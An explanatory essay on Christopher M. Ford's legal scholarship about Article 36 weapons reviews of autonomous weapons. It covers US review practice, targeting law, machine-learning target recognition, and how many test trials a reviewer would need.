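# Christopher M. Ford on Legal Weapons Reviews of Autonomous Systems

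## What is a legal weapons review, and how did Ford come to write about it?

A legal weapons review is how a state determines, before its forces use a weapon, whether international law forbids that weapon in some or all circumstances. Lawyers also call it an Article 36 review, after the article that requires it in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined the treaty but still reviews its weapons. Most of the rules a reviewer applies come from the law of armed conflict, which governs how armed forces may fight.

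Legal weapons reviews developed around weapons such as rifles and bombs, whose effects engineers can measure on a test range. Christopher M. Ford, a US Army lawyer, examined whether these reviews can also be used to judge autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without human involvement and whose behaviour therefore depends on software.

Ford entered active duty in 2003. According to *Lt. Col. Chris Ford*, his contributor profile on the national security law site Just Security, he served as a brigade's lawyer in Baghdad, taught at West Point and advised a special operations task force in the Philippines. He then joined the Stockton Center, the part of the US Naval War College that studies international law, as a military professor. In April 2016 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of arms, held their third informal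 expert meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva. The programme from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists Ford on a 13 April panel about the law of armed conflict, with Article 36 procedures first on the agenda. Within days, he and Chris Jenks, a law professor who also spoke there, published an account of the meeting on Just Security.

Ford's main text, *Autonomous Weapons and International Law*, appeared in the South Carolina Law Review in 2017. He wrote it in a personal capacity after talking to people on several sides of the argument, and he thanks Navy researchers, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and Human Rights Watch, which wants a ban on such weapons. (Christopher A. Ford, the former State Department official who wrote *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons* in 2020, is a different person.) Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), who were working on the same problem,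 reported from a conference in Stockholm in *Article 36 Reviews* that cyber weapons, artificial intelligence with robotics, and human enhancement all raise similar difficulties for reviewers. Buchan (2026) continues the discussion in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, as do Wood and Hamilton (2026) in *Winning by the Rules*.

### What Article 36 requires

Article 36, a single sentence, applies whenever a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a weapon, means or method of warfare that is new to it. The state must determine whether using the weapon, means or method would, "in some or all circumstances", break the Protocol or any other rule of international law that binds that state.

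The four triggering events range from the first design idea to an off-the-shelf purchase. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006), counts a weapon as new if the state is acquiring it for the first time, however old the design. The state should also look again at a weapon it already owns if it modifies the weapon or joins a treaty that may affect the weapon's legality. A buyer has to do its own review rather than simply rely on the manufacturer's assurance or another government's verdict.

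Soldiers can misuse almost any weapon, so the reviewer considers its normal or expected use rather than every conceivable misuse. Examining the hardware alone is not enough, because the same weapon may pass when forces use it one way and fail when they use it another. Some weapons are unlawful however anyone uses them, and the ICRC gives poison as an example. Many more are lawful within limits. For instance, if a weapon destroys everything within a very wide radius, a commander may have no lawful way to use it against a few military targets in a town. In such a case, the ICRC advises attaching conditions to the approval and writing them into the rules of engagement.

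The treaty leaves nearly everything else to each state. It names no reviewing body and sets no method or standard of evidence. A government may give the job to one lawyer or to a committee, and most states with a formal mechanism have placed it under the defence ministry. The ICRC recommends involving military, medical, technical and environmental experts, and finds it hard to see how a state could go ahead with a purchase after an unfavourable verdict. It derives only a few firm procedural duties from the Protocol. A party must have a standing procedure and share it with other parties, but need not publish its reviewers' conclusions. In 2006 the ICRC knew of only a limited number of states with a procedure.

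### Why the United States reviews weapons

Two Army lawyers, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, address the American position in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, written after a symposium in May 2025. States do not generally regard Article 36 as customary law, which binds countries whether or not they have signed a treaty. McKee and Colclough nevertheless see an implied responsibility to assess new weapons, because states have agreed to respect the law of armed conflict, to instruct their forces in it and not to use unlawful weapons. The ICRC similarly argues that the duty "arguably" falls on every state. This reasoning is sound, since a government that may not use unlawful weapons needs some way to find out which ones are unlawful, but it does not settle what the review must look like or when it must happen.

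In practice the American duty rests on the Defense Department's own policy, which is older than the treaty. The Department of Defense (2017), answering a questionnaire from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, traced its written requirement to an instruction of October 1974. It also cited an earlier case from the First World War, when the Army's lawyers advised that newly designed armour-piercing ammunition was lawful. According to a 1920 history of the ammunition, pilots still hesitated to use it because they feared what the Germans would do to them if they were captured.

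Two directives now carry the requirement, both in versions that the Department of Defense's *Other Official Documents Related to the Law of War* dates to 2020. Directive 2311.01 requires a legal review of every new or modified weapon, and Directive 5000.01 requires an authorised attorney to conduct it. Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, refers back to these general rules. For the substance, the lawyer turns to the Department's Law of War Manual and its three questions:

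1. Is the weapon's intended use calculated to cause superfluous injury? This is the manual's version of the ban on unnecessary suffering.
2. Is the weapon inherently indiscriminate, because nobody can aim it at a specific military objective or control its effects?
3. Does it belong to a class of weapons that a specific rule prohibits, such as lasers designed to blind?

A yes to any of the three questions rules the weapon out. If all the answers are no, the lawyer looks for restrictions specific to that type of weapon, such as those on mines, and checks the planned use against them. The lawyer may also recommend training, doctrine or rules of engagement. Ford worked from an earlier edition of the manual, but McKee and Colclough still give the same three questions as current policy. The Lieber Institute's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023) describes the manual's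 third update, which dealt with the presumption of civilian status and the checking of targets.

American practice is narrower than Article 36 in some respects. The Department of Defense does not specifically require reviews of new methods of warfare, although its lawyers often consider a new method when they review the weapon that goes with it. A reviewing lawyer can advise on conditions for a weapon's use but cannot impose them alone. The Department also holds that targeting questions generally do not determine whether a weapon is lawful, because answering them often requires the facts of a particular operation.

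Ford writes that lawyers widely accept that a review should cover both the weapon and its planned circumstances of use: the targets, terrain, weather, duration and human role. He cites the manual in support, but the phrase he takes from it, a weapon's "intended use", is part of the question about superfluous injury. It does not require an American reviewer to ask whether the weapon will pick out the right targets where the Army plans to use it.

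In the United States, each military department's Judge Advocate General, its senior uniformed lawyer, is responsible for reviewing that department's weapons, except that the Air Force's most secret programmes go to its civilian general counsel. Army Regulation 27-53 governs the Army's reviews. The 1979 version was in force when Ford's article came out. The current one, the U.S. Army's *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems* (2019), covers any intended development or procurement, expressly including off-the-shelf purchases and equipment rushed into service. As McKee and Colclough explain, the National Security Law Division reviews weapons on the Judge Advocate General's behalf and must do so before troops receive them. If soldiers later modify a weapon and substantially change its intended use or anticipated effects, the original opinion lapses and the Division must review the weapon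 again.

### A rifle round under review

States need not publish their findings, so the following case is hypothetical. It combines the kinds of evidence that the American armed services and the ICRC list in their published guidance. Suppose the Army wants a new rifle bullet that will penetrate body armour at longer range.

The office developing the bullet sends the lawyers a description of it, its mission and its intended effect on a target, along with test reports and laboratory studies. The Navy's instructions, which are more detailed than the Army's old regulation, would add a list of parts, the plan for using the round, and a comparison of its accuracy with that of similar ammunition that has passed review. The ICRC suggests considering the expected size of the wound, the likely death rate among those hit, and any disfigurement specific to the design. If the file has too little information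 about injuries, the Army's lawyers can ask the Surgeon General for more.

The lawyer might begin with the specific bans, because they are the quickest to check. The ICRC's list includes an 1868 declaration against explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grammes, an 1899 declaration against bullets that expand or flatten easily in the body, and a 1980 protocol on fragments that X-rays cannot detect. A ban counts only if it binds the reviewing state. The developer's drawings and the firing tests should show whether the bullet explodes, flattens or leaves fragments that X-rays would miss.

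Deciding whether the bullet causes superfluous injury takes more judgement, because the lawyer has to weigh the medical evidence against the military purpose. If the new bullet makes a somewhat worse wound than the old one because it has to get through armour, there is a military reason for the difference. A feature that only made wounds harder to treat would have no such reason. It is easier to judge whether the bullet is indiscriminate, because a soldier can aim a rifle at one person and the accuracy figures show how closely the shots fall to the point of aim.

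The review produces a legal opinion on whether the Army's acquisition of the round is consistent with international law, perhaps with advice on training or restrictions. The opinion remains valid as long as the bullet and its intended use stay the same, and Ford remarks that a bullet performs the same by day as by night.

### The rules left to the soldier

The soldier with the rifle, or the commander who plans the attack, decides whom to shoot by applying three rules on the spot, and the opinion does not cover that decision.

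Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A school is normally a civilian object, but it can become a military objective while troops fight from it.

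Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. It does not require the harm and the advantage to balance. It also does not apply where no civilians or civilian objects are at risk, as might be the case in a remote desert.

Precautions in attack are the feasible steps that planners and commanders must take to spare civilians. They include checking that the target is military, and cancelling or suspending the attack if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful. Ford reads this duty as running continuously from the moment someone activates a weapon until it engages its target.

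A rifle shot hits its target within seconds of a person's decision to fire. Ford imagines an anti-aircraft weapon that someone activates in January and that engages an aircraft in April. Whether it distinguishes military from civilian aircraft in April depends on its software and on limits that people set months before. A reviewer who looks only at wounds and accuracy will miss how the weapon makes that distinction, which is what matters most to civilians.

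Ford argues that whether an autonomous weapon complies with the law of armed conflict depends on its design and on how people use it, so these weapons cannot be judged lawful or unlawful as a class. He prefers the term "autonomy-enabled weapon" because he regards autonomy as a capability that engineers build from several technologies. He concludes that existing law is sufficient to ensure that most of these weapons operate lawfully.

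Weapon reviews take up only about four of the article's 66 pages. They follow some thirty pages on targeting law and control, which the discussion of reviews relies on heavily. In the roughly sixteen pages on accountability that come after, Ford returns to testing because it affects what a commander can claim not to have known. If tests have shown that a weapon cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians, and a commander has been told so, the commander can no longer plead ignorance when it kills civilians.

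## Can a weapon fail its review because it is autonomous?

Ford argues that a weapon can hardly ever fail its review because it is autonomous. He distinguishes weapons that are unlawful in themselves, which nobody may use anywhere, from lawful weapons used unlawfully, and he expects autonomy to matter almost entirely to the use. Schmitt and Thurnher, two lawyers at the Naval War College, illustrate the difference in *Out of the Loop* (2013) with the Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the Gulf War of 1990–91. Firing a Scud at a city was unlawful because it was too inaccurate to hit a military target there, but the missile itself was lawful because it was accurate enough to use against troops in open desert or a very large base.

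### Why autonomy alone is not a defect

The rule against unnecessary suffering concerns what a weapon does to the person it hits. A bullet makes the same wound whether a soldier or a computer fires it, so Ford does not think autonomy itself could break the rule. An autonomous aircraft might carry a forbidden munition, such as a bomb whose fragments surgeons cannot easily find. Schmitt and Thurnher accept that the combination would be unlawful in itself, but the reason would be the bomb rather than the aircraft's autonomy.

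Ford takes the same view of the ban on inherently indiscriminate weapons, but he gives it only a sentence. Schmitt and Thurnher supply the reasoning. They argue that even a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians may be lawful if its users send it where there are no civilians, such as against tanks in a remote desert or from warships on the high seas far from shipping routes. Its users must be able to confine it to such an area, and arguably to a limited period, since few places stay empty for long. They say an autonomous weapon would fail its review if it were designed to attack people in cities but lacked the sensors and software to tell fighters from residents.

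Ford refuses to judge autonomous weapons as a class because they differ so much. The Global Hawk, an unarmed American surveillance aircraft, can navigate and refuel by itself, and neither function raises any question under the law of armed conflict. He also imagines a weapon that attacks a particular building but switches itself off if civilians appear, so its autonomous function can only make the attack safer. A reviewer can therefore judge only a particular system in its planned circumstances of use, which Ford concedes is harder.

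### The chart of autonomy

Ford describes a particular system using the American military theorist John Boyd's "OODA loop", which divides any action into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. He rates the autonomy of each function separately, on four levels, because a system may be highly autonomous in one function and barely autonomous in another.

| Level | Examples | Observe | Orient | Decide | Act |
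|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | M114 howitzer | A person directs the search for information | A person analyses it with a computer's help | A person ranks targets and picks time and place | The computer fires on command |
| II | Cruise missile, Paladin artillery, Abrams tank | The computer gathers data at a person's direction | The computer applies preset criteria, with human input | The computer ranks targets and a person approves | The computer proposes an attack and waits for approval |
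| III | Phalanx, Harpy, Patriot in automatic mode | The computer gathers data by preset criteria | The computer applies preset criteria alone | The computer picks targets within preset limits | The computer attacks within preset limits, generally predictably |
| IV | None yet | The computer gathers data without direction and reports to nobody | Analysis is unseen and unpredictable | Targeting is unseen and unpredictable | Actions may be unpredictable in time and space |

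The Phalanx is a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, and the Harpy is an Israeli drone that circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. Both attack without a person approving each attack. Ford still regards the Phalanx as fully under human control, because an operator has entered the conditions under which it fires and can be reasonably certain how it will behave. He thinks critics' worries apply only to levels III and IV of the "decide" and "act" columns.

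### A weapon that nobody can predict

Level IV is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. Additional Protocol I treats an attack as indiscriminate if it uses a weapon that "cannot be directed at a specific military objective". When Ford discusses human control, he cites a dictionary to treat "directed" as a synonym for "controlled". If targeting at level IV is unseen and unpredictable, nobody seems to control it, which would mean that nobody directs the weapon and that it is unlawful in itself. Ford neither draws this conclusion nor rules it out.

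Ford's text allows a partial answer, because he counts programming as control if the program works with reasonable certainty in the environment where people use it. He also holds that people control every weapon through its effects and through limits on where and when it operates. A commander who could reliably confine a level IV weapon to an empty stretch of desert for one hour would still have some control over what it hit. The overall result, such as the destruction of a tank, might also be predictable even if the steps towards it were not.

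However, according to the chart, level IV actions may be unpredictable in those same two respects, time and space. Ford also says that control depends on an interface through which the operator can affect the weapon, but at level IV the computer reports nothing to a human controller. On his premises, a level IV weapon is lawful in itself only if limits set beforehand will hold. If they will not, the weapon should fail its review wherever the state plans to use it. Schmitt and Thurnher's requirement that users be able to confine the weapon leads to much the same result.

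Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014), in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, do not quite resolve the problem of control. They point out that the ban on uncontrollable effects is meant for things like a spreading virus, and that it covers a weapon's effects and not "an uncontrolled weapon". That is a fair reading of the ban, but the Protocol deals with weapons that nobody can direct at a military objective in a separate clause, which Ford reads as requiring control. Anderson and colleagues satisfy that clause by assuming a weapon with parameters reliable enough to strike specific targets as discriminately as the law requires of a soldier. That assumption is in doubt at level IV.

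The chart also narrows what Ford has shown. Earlier, he suggests that an autonomous system differs from an automated one because its individual actions are not readily predictable. By that test, the Phalanx and the Harpy are automated, and the only autonomous weapons on the chart are ones that did not exist when he wrote. His claim that the law of armed conflict is adequate covers only weapons that exist or are likely in the near future, so it does not apply to most of level IV.

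### The person burying a bomb

Ford tests distinction with the example of a civilian burying a bomb beside a road. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Ford follows the ICRC's guidance on direct participation, and burying the bomb meets its three conditions: the act is likely to cause enough harm, would cause that harm directly, and is connected to the fighting.

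Ford imagines a weapon with a radar that detects someone digging and a spectrograph that detects the chemical signature of explosives. It attacks only if both sensors give a positive result and nobody else is nearby. If other people are present, it can follow the target until they are gone. The difficulty is deciding when the person stops being a lawful target. Under the ICRC's guidance, the person remains one on the way to and from planting the explosives, until "physically separated from the operation", which depends on the circumstances. The American position is that such people remain targets until they have permanently stopped taking part. States with different positions could therefore need different software for the same weapon.

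Ford admits that the guidance is hard for soldiers to apply and even harder for programmers, but he thinks the problem can be overcome. He proposes four control mechanisms. Commanders can use a weapon sophisticated enough to recognise when the person has left the operation. They can restrict a weapon's area, duration or types of target so that the question never arises. They can also send the weapon updates that identify particular people as participants, or keep a human operator involved.

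The example is more convincing about timing than about identity. A deminer digging up a bomb would set off both sensors, and so might a villager moving one away from a house. More accurate sensors would not help, because both readings would be correct. These people differ from the bomber in their purpose, and the weapon would need other evidence of that. Restricting the weapon and involving humans address this problem more convincingly than making the weapon more sophisticated.

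### Three battalions of tanks

To apply the proportionality rule, a machine must compare civilian harm with military advantage. Ford thinks computers are well suited to estimating civilian harm, since they can combine data on blast, building materials and the likely presence of civilians. He considers military advantage much harder for them to assess, because it depends on how the battle is going.

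In his example the enemy has three tank battalions, A, B and C, with 58 tanks each. The commander makes the destruction of A the main effort, so a tank in A is worth more than a tank in B or C. One autonomous weapon attacks each battalion, and its programmers have given it a value for each target. As the battle goes on and the number of tanks falls, each remaining tank becomes more valuable. The weapon attacking A therefore needs to take account of losses in B, which it may have no way of observing. Ford applies the four mechanisms as follows:

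- **Sophistication:** the three weapons share data, or observe losses across the battlefield, and recalculate the values.
- **Restriction:** the weapon operates only briefly, or destroys five tanks and returns, so that the values have little time to change.
- **Updates:** human operators tell the weapon attacking A how many tanks B and C have left.
- **Human involvement:** an operator controls or supervises the weapon throughout.

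If civilians are at risk in this example, a weapon with out-of-date information would undervalue the remaining tanks and so not make some attacks that the law allows. Civilians are in more danger when a target loses value and the weapon still treats it as important. Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of a command post. An attack on it that would kill five civilians offers more military advantage early in a war than once the enemy's forces are in disarray.

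Marco Sassóli, an international lawyer, argued in 2014 that autonomous weapons could not apply proportionality unless they were "constantly updated about military operations and plans". He considered this the most serious legal argument against leaving weapons fully autonomous for long periods. Ford calls the point insightful and agrees that a weapon left alone for a considerable time will probably need updates. He disputes only "constantly", because some targets, such as an enemy headquarters, keep their value. But a headquarters may lose its value once its army begins to collapse. Ford's answer holds for a single short battle, though Sassóli was writing about considerable periods.

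Ford also acknowledges that a weapon under significant human control, or one that relies on human updates, may no longer count as autonomous. So two of his four mechanisms keep a weapon lawful partly by making it less autonomous. Restriction removes much of the endurance that makes autonomy attractive. Only sophistication leaves the weapon's independence intact, but it depends most on technology that armed forces may not have.

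### The case that these weapons cannot comply

Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that telling a fighter from a civilian, or from a soldier who is surrendering, often means judging intentions from tone of voice, facial expression and body language. Proportionality depends on what a reasonable commander would do, and no programmer can foresee every situation in which that question will arise. The organisation therefore thinks fully autonomous weapons are unlikely ever to comply reliably with these requirements.

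Human Rights Watch also rejects the argument that a weapon is acceptable because it could be used lawfully in places such as empty deserts. It argues that once armed forces have a weapon, they will use it beyond the cases that justified it. Defenders of cluster munitions used to describe lawful attacks on isolated targets, but armed forces then used the weapons in populated areas of Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006.

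Ford replies to objections of this kind, which the organisation had already raised in 2012, by considering the required judgements separately. He argues that software can be made to recognise a uniform or a tank, and that civilians who hide their part in the fighting are hard for people to identify too. Current systems may be unable to make some judgements, such as whether the enemy will put a stock of aluminium to military use, but commanders can make those judgements for the weapon or forbid it to make such decisions. If a weapon cannot distinguish its targets in a crowded place, using it there is unlawful, but that is no reason to prohibit it at sea. Schmitt and Thurnher add that human judgement can also fail. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing.

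Part of Human Rights Watch's case is a forecast about technology, and AI has advanced much further since 2016 than the organisation expected. Its argument about timing does not depend on that forecast. Human Rights Watch argues that deciding to deploy a weapon is different from deciding to attack, and that an attack must be proportionate under the conditions when it happens. Schmitt and Thurnher answer that people still make the legal judgement, only earlier, when they program the weapon's limits and order it into battle. They accept that the order becomes less reasonable the longer the weapon goes without human input. William Boothby, a former Royal Air Force lawyer whom Ford quotes, holds that whoever launches such a mission has "decided upon" the attacks that follow, and must be satisfied before the launch that the choices the weapon is allowed to make are lawful.

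The earlier judgement is good enough for a missile interceptor that its crew switches on for ten minutes, but not for a weapon that operates for several weeks in a city. Ford comes close to conceding this when he demands updates. The warning about cluster munitions is a good reason to doubt what governments tell their reviewers about planned use, but it does not show that every use would be unlawful.

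### Whether the review includes targeting law

All of this matters to a reviewer only if the review covers distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack, and lawyers disagree about whether it does. American practice under the Law of War Manual generally leaves such questions to those who plan an operation, and Schmitt and Thurnher defend this division. They argue that a reviewer cannot judge proportionality in advance, because it depends on the civilians at risk and the advantage expected in a particular attack, and that the same is true of precautions. They allow one exception, for a weapon that will inevitably harm civilians to a predictable extent, such as malicious software written for a specific cyberattack.

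The principle of distinction is harder to exclude from the review. Schmitt and Thurnher would fail the weapon intended for cities because it cannot distinguish civilians from combatants there, although the same weapon might be harmless in a desert. Their test of whether a weapon is unlawful in itself therefore includes some of the circumstances of its use.

The ICRC's guide calls for a wider review that considers how a weapon's users expect to fight with it. The wording of Article 36 supports this view, at least for parties to the Protocol, because it refers to any breach of the Protocol, which contains the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions.

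Boothby's position is harder to place. Schmitt and Thurnher cite his 2009 book on weapons law to support leaving proportionality out. Ford cites the same book for the view that advance programming can satisfy the duty to take precautions if it controls the timing, place, target and means of attack. In *Weapons and the International Rule of Law*, the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's proceedings of a 2016 conference, Boothby doubts that a ban would add much, because the autonomous technologies that Human Rights Watch wants to prohibit would probably fail a review under existing law. They could hardly fail because of the wounds they cause, so he must expect reviewers to examine how a weapon selects or checks its targets.

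Ford sides with the wider view in requiring reviewers to consider the planned circumstances of use, but he never states whether proportionality belongs in the review. His tank example suggests that part of it does. The usual reason for leaving targeting law out is that a person will apply it later, with the facts at hand. If software will apply it instead, its ability to do so is a property of the weapon, like the accuracy of a rifle. A reviewer still cannot know whether a particular attack will be proportionate, but can establish whether the weapon can be told that its target has lost its value and, if it can't, how long its last instructions are likely to remain sound.

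## Can testing show how a learning weapon will behave?

If software will choose a weapon's targets, a reviewer needs evidence of how well it chooses, and most of that evidence has to come from tests. Ford expects many autonomous weapons to rely on machine learning, in which a computer derives the rules for recognising a target from examples instead of following rules engineers wrote. He argues that tests of such a weapon are useful only if they reproduce the conditions in which forces will use it. Such testing can take thousands of trials, and the law does not set a maximum error rate.

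### How software learns to recognise a tank

The most common method is supervised learning. Engineers collect images, possibly millions, and people label each one as a tank, a truck or something else. The software treats an image as a grid of numbers, combines them using a large set of adjustable values called weights, and produces a score for each label. For every training image, a program measures how far the scores are from the human label and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the average error becomes small. The engineers can then stop changing the weights and test the software on images they did not use in training. If the software is to control a weapon, they also choose a threshold, such as a tank score of 0.95, below which the weapon will not attack.

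Nobody has to define a tank. Training strengthens the system's reliance on whatever patterns in the images reduce its average error. These may be the tracks and the gun barrel, or something else that tends to appear in pictures of tanks.

Ford describes two ways training can go wrong. If people label pictures of trucks as tanks, the software becomes worse at recognising both. The pictures can also be unrepresentative. If they show tanks only in woods, the software may learn to treat trees as part of what identifies a tank, and then fail to recognise one in a desert or in mountains.

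Ford mostly stresses that the weapon will miss its target, which is a military problem more than a legal one. Civilians are in danger when the weapon attacks something that is not a target. A weapon trained on mislabelled trucks may attack a farmer's truck, and one that associates tanks with trees may mistake a forestry vehicle for a tank. The pictures of civilian vehicles matter as much as the pictures of tanks, because trees are a useful clue only if the engineers photographed the other vehicles somewhere else. If they photographed trucks in the same woods, trees would not help the software tell trucks from tanks, and it would be less likely to rely on them.

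### Why a reliability check can miss the fault

Ford points out that software that fails this way "is not malfunctioning". Every component works, and the fault lies in the training. An ordinary reliability check looks for broken parts and inconsistent results. The software trained in the woods could pass, because it would give the same wrong answer every time someone showed it the same tank in the desert.

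Testing the software on images that engineers kept back from training may not help either, because dangerous software could still score close to 100 per cent. These images usually come from the same collection as the training images, so if the collection contains no desert, the test will contain none. False labels can be even harder to detect. If the people who labelled the test images also labelled trucks as tanks, the test will count it as correct when the software does the same.

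Target recognition has failed in this way before. *New capabilities in warfare* (Backstrom and Henderson 2013), which Ford quotes on the engineering knowledge that a review requires, cites a 2008 report by two American advisory boards on defence and intelligence science. According to the report, automatic target recognition had worked in the laboratory but had not proved reliable on real data from the field, which the boards contrasted with the "unrealistic controlled data" used to assess the algorithms. Image recognition has improved enormously since then, but better software does not by itself make the test data match the battlefield.

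To show that software might recognise members of an armed force, Ford quotes a 2016 New York Times report on American tests of a drone with "a spooky ability to discern soldier from civilian". The passage he quotes gives no error rate and does not describe the light or weather, so by his own standard it would be of very little use to a reviewer.

### The Harpy in dry, sunny weather

To show why test conditions matter, Ford supposes that the Harpy, the radar-hunting drone, distinguished military from civilian objects 98 per cent of the time in tests in dry, sunny weather. A reviewer could use that result to judge the Harpy in those conditions, but it would be irrelevant to its use at night, in rain or in fog. Ford also wants each review to specify the circumstances of use that it approves. This implies that a review should approve a weapon only for conditions in which it has been tested.

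The Harpy is an odd example because it finds its targets by their radar signals, which darkness does not affect. The example would better suit a weapon with a camera. The number of civilian radars nearby, such as those at airports and on ships, might matter more for the Harpy. Engineers therefore have to work out which conditions matter for a particular sensor before they plan the tests.

The 98 per cent figure also needs more explanation than Ford gives. If it came from 100 trials with two errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 6 per cent, at a 95 per cent confidence level. If it came from 1,000 trials with 20 errors, the upper limit would be just under 3 per cent.

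Even if the figure were exact, it would not show what share of the weapon's targets would be civilian. Suppose a weapon classifies 98 per cent of military radars and 98 per cent of civilian radars correctly. In an area with 10 military radars and 490 civilian ones, it would on average identify 9.8 military radars correctly and mistake 9.8 civilian ones for military, so half of its targets would be civilian. With 490 military radars and 10 civilian ones, only about one target in 2,400 would be civilian. A reviewer needs separate error rates for military and civilian objects, and an estimate of how many of each the weapon will encounter.

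### How many trials would be enough?

The following example does not come from Ford. Suppose a reviewer wants to be 95 per cent confident that a weapon misidentifies fewer than one object in 100 in a particular set of conditions. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 per cent, the chance of 299 successes in a row would be 0.99^299, or about 4.95 per cent, and a higher failure rate would make such a run even less likely. So 299 trials without a failure would give the reviewer that confidence. If one trial fails, the testers need 473 trials in all to support the same conclusion.

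Now suppose that forces may use the weapon by day or night, in clear weather, rain or fog, and in desert, woods, mountains or towns. These conditions make 24 combinations. At 20 trials a day, testing each combination 299 times would take almost a year.

| What the reviewer wants to establish | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| Failure rate below 1 per cent in one combination | 299 |
| The same in each of 24 combinations, with 95 per cent confidence about each one separately | 7,176 |
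| The same, with 95 per cent confidence about all 24 together | 14,760 |
| The same in each of 12 combinations, if light makes no difference, with 95 per cent confidence about each one separately | 3,588 |

A weapon with a true failure rate of 0.1 per cent in every combination, a tenth of the maximum allowed, would still have less than a one in a thousand chance of completing the 7,176 trials without a failure. A realistic programme has to allow for some failures and so needs more trials.

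The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that they fairly sample the conditions, that the failure rate stays constant and that testers notice every failure. Showing the weapon the same tank 299 times on one foggy morning would not provide 299 independent trials or a fair sample of foggy conditions. An enemy with camouflage and decoys also makes a fair sample harder to get, because the enemy will look for cases that testers left out. If the weapon keeps learning in the field, the test results apply only to an earlier version of its software.

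Testers can run fewer trials by using results from one set of conditions to estimate performance in another. They do not need to vary the light if engineers show that it does not affect the sensor. They can also fit a statistical model in which trials in desert rain contribute to the estimate for mountain rain. If the effects of light, weather and terrain were independent of each other, the model would have seven quantities to estimate instead of 24. But assuming independence is risky for learned software, because a system that copes with rain in the woods and with dry sand may still fail on wet sand.

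Pooling all the conditions into one set of 299 trials would save the most trials, but it could hide the fault that Ford describes. A weapon might fail 20 per cent of the time in one combination, such as fog over a town at night, and never fail in the other 23. If all 24 combinations were equally common, its average failure rate would be 0.83 per cent. The weapon would meet the 1 per cent requirement but be unfit for use in those conditions.

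Simulation makes each trial much cheaper, since a computer can generate any number of foggy mornings. However, the people who build the simulator must know what fog does to the sensor. If they overlook the same effects as the people who collected the training images, the simulated trials will leave out those effects too. Testers could use simulation to find the combinations of conditions in which the weapon does badly, then concentrate their field trials there. If the simulated and field results agree, a reviewer has some reason to trust the simulator in similar conditions, but much less in very different ones.

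### From an error rate to a legal verdict

Even if tests establish a failure rate of 1 per cent, no rule in the law of armed conflict determines whether that is low enough. Ford approaches the problem through the rules on doubt in Additional Protocol I, which require an attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. He cites the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who proposed an "ethical governor" to keep a machine's actions within preset limits. Arkin suggested that programmers could express uncertainty in categories, such as weak, medium and strong, or as a continuous number.

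The simplest program would allow an attack only at 100 per cent certainty. Ford observes that the law requires reasonable rather than absolute certainty, and he concedes that it is unclear what "reasonable" means mathematically. He cites the American Law of War Manual, but the Department of Defense has since rewritten its passages on doubt.

The Department held in its original 2015 manual that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status, according to a commentary in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) series. Another article in the series quotes the Department's concern that such a presumption could encourage defenders to neglect their duty to keep military objectives apart from civilians. Since July 2023 the manual has required commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.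 Commanders must have an honest and genuine belief that the target is military, and they may not attack on mere speculation.

The new text also supports Ford, because it rejects any "fixed standard of evidence or proof". What is reasonable depends on circumstances that may include the time available, the risk to civilians from a mistake, the risk to friendly forces and the expected military advantage. Caroline Krass, then the Department's General Counsel, wrote for the Lieber Institute that the law still allows commanders to make timely decisions in high-intensity conflicts.

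For a programmer, the presumption means the weapon should not fire unless there is evidence that the target is military. The software therefore needs a way to classify an object as unknown. If it can only choose between "tank" and "truck", it will label a tractor as one or the other.

Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and former Army intelligence officer, argues in the Lieber Institute series that a presumption has little value unless people know how much information it takes to rebut it. He objects that "good faith" normally refers to an honest belief, while "reasonable" is an objective test, and that the manual does not make clear how the two relate. This difficulty is greater with software because a programmer has to set a numerical threshold, such as 0.8 or 0.99, whereas a commander can apply a standard without one. Software also has no honest beliefs, so the belief must belong to the commander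 who sends the weapon out, and it must rest largely on the test results.

A threshold set at a tank score of 0.95 represents a 95 per cent chance of a tank only if testers have found that about 95 per cent of the objects with that score are tanks. They would have to check this again in other conditions and in places with a different mix of vehicles.

A single pass mark for every mission would be a mistake because the acceptable risk varies with the circumstances. A ship's crew with a missile approaching over open sea has seconds to act and may have no civilians nearby. A weapon searching for military trucks on a public road can usually wait, and most of the trucks it detects may be civilian. The reviewer can record the error rates for each set of conditions and reject any use in which no reasonable commander who knew those rates would rely on the weapon. This fits the test in the Yugoslavia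 tribunal's 2003 Galić judgment, which Backstrom and Henderson cite. The tribunal asked whether an attacker could reasonably believe, with the information available, that a normally civilian object was contributing to military action. The information available to a commander would include the weapon's test results.

### Fewer people to check the tests

SIPRI (2015), the Stockholm peace research institute, warned that reviews of autonomous weapons require complex procedures and considerable money and technical expertise. It wanted reviewers to test performance and also to evaluate the risk of an unintended loss of control. Ford's examples of training data do not cover that risk. For example, a weapon might recognise every tank correctly but keep attacking after its operators ordered it to stop.

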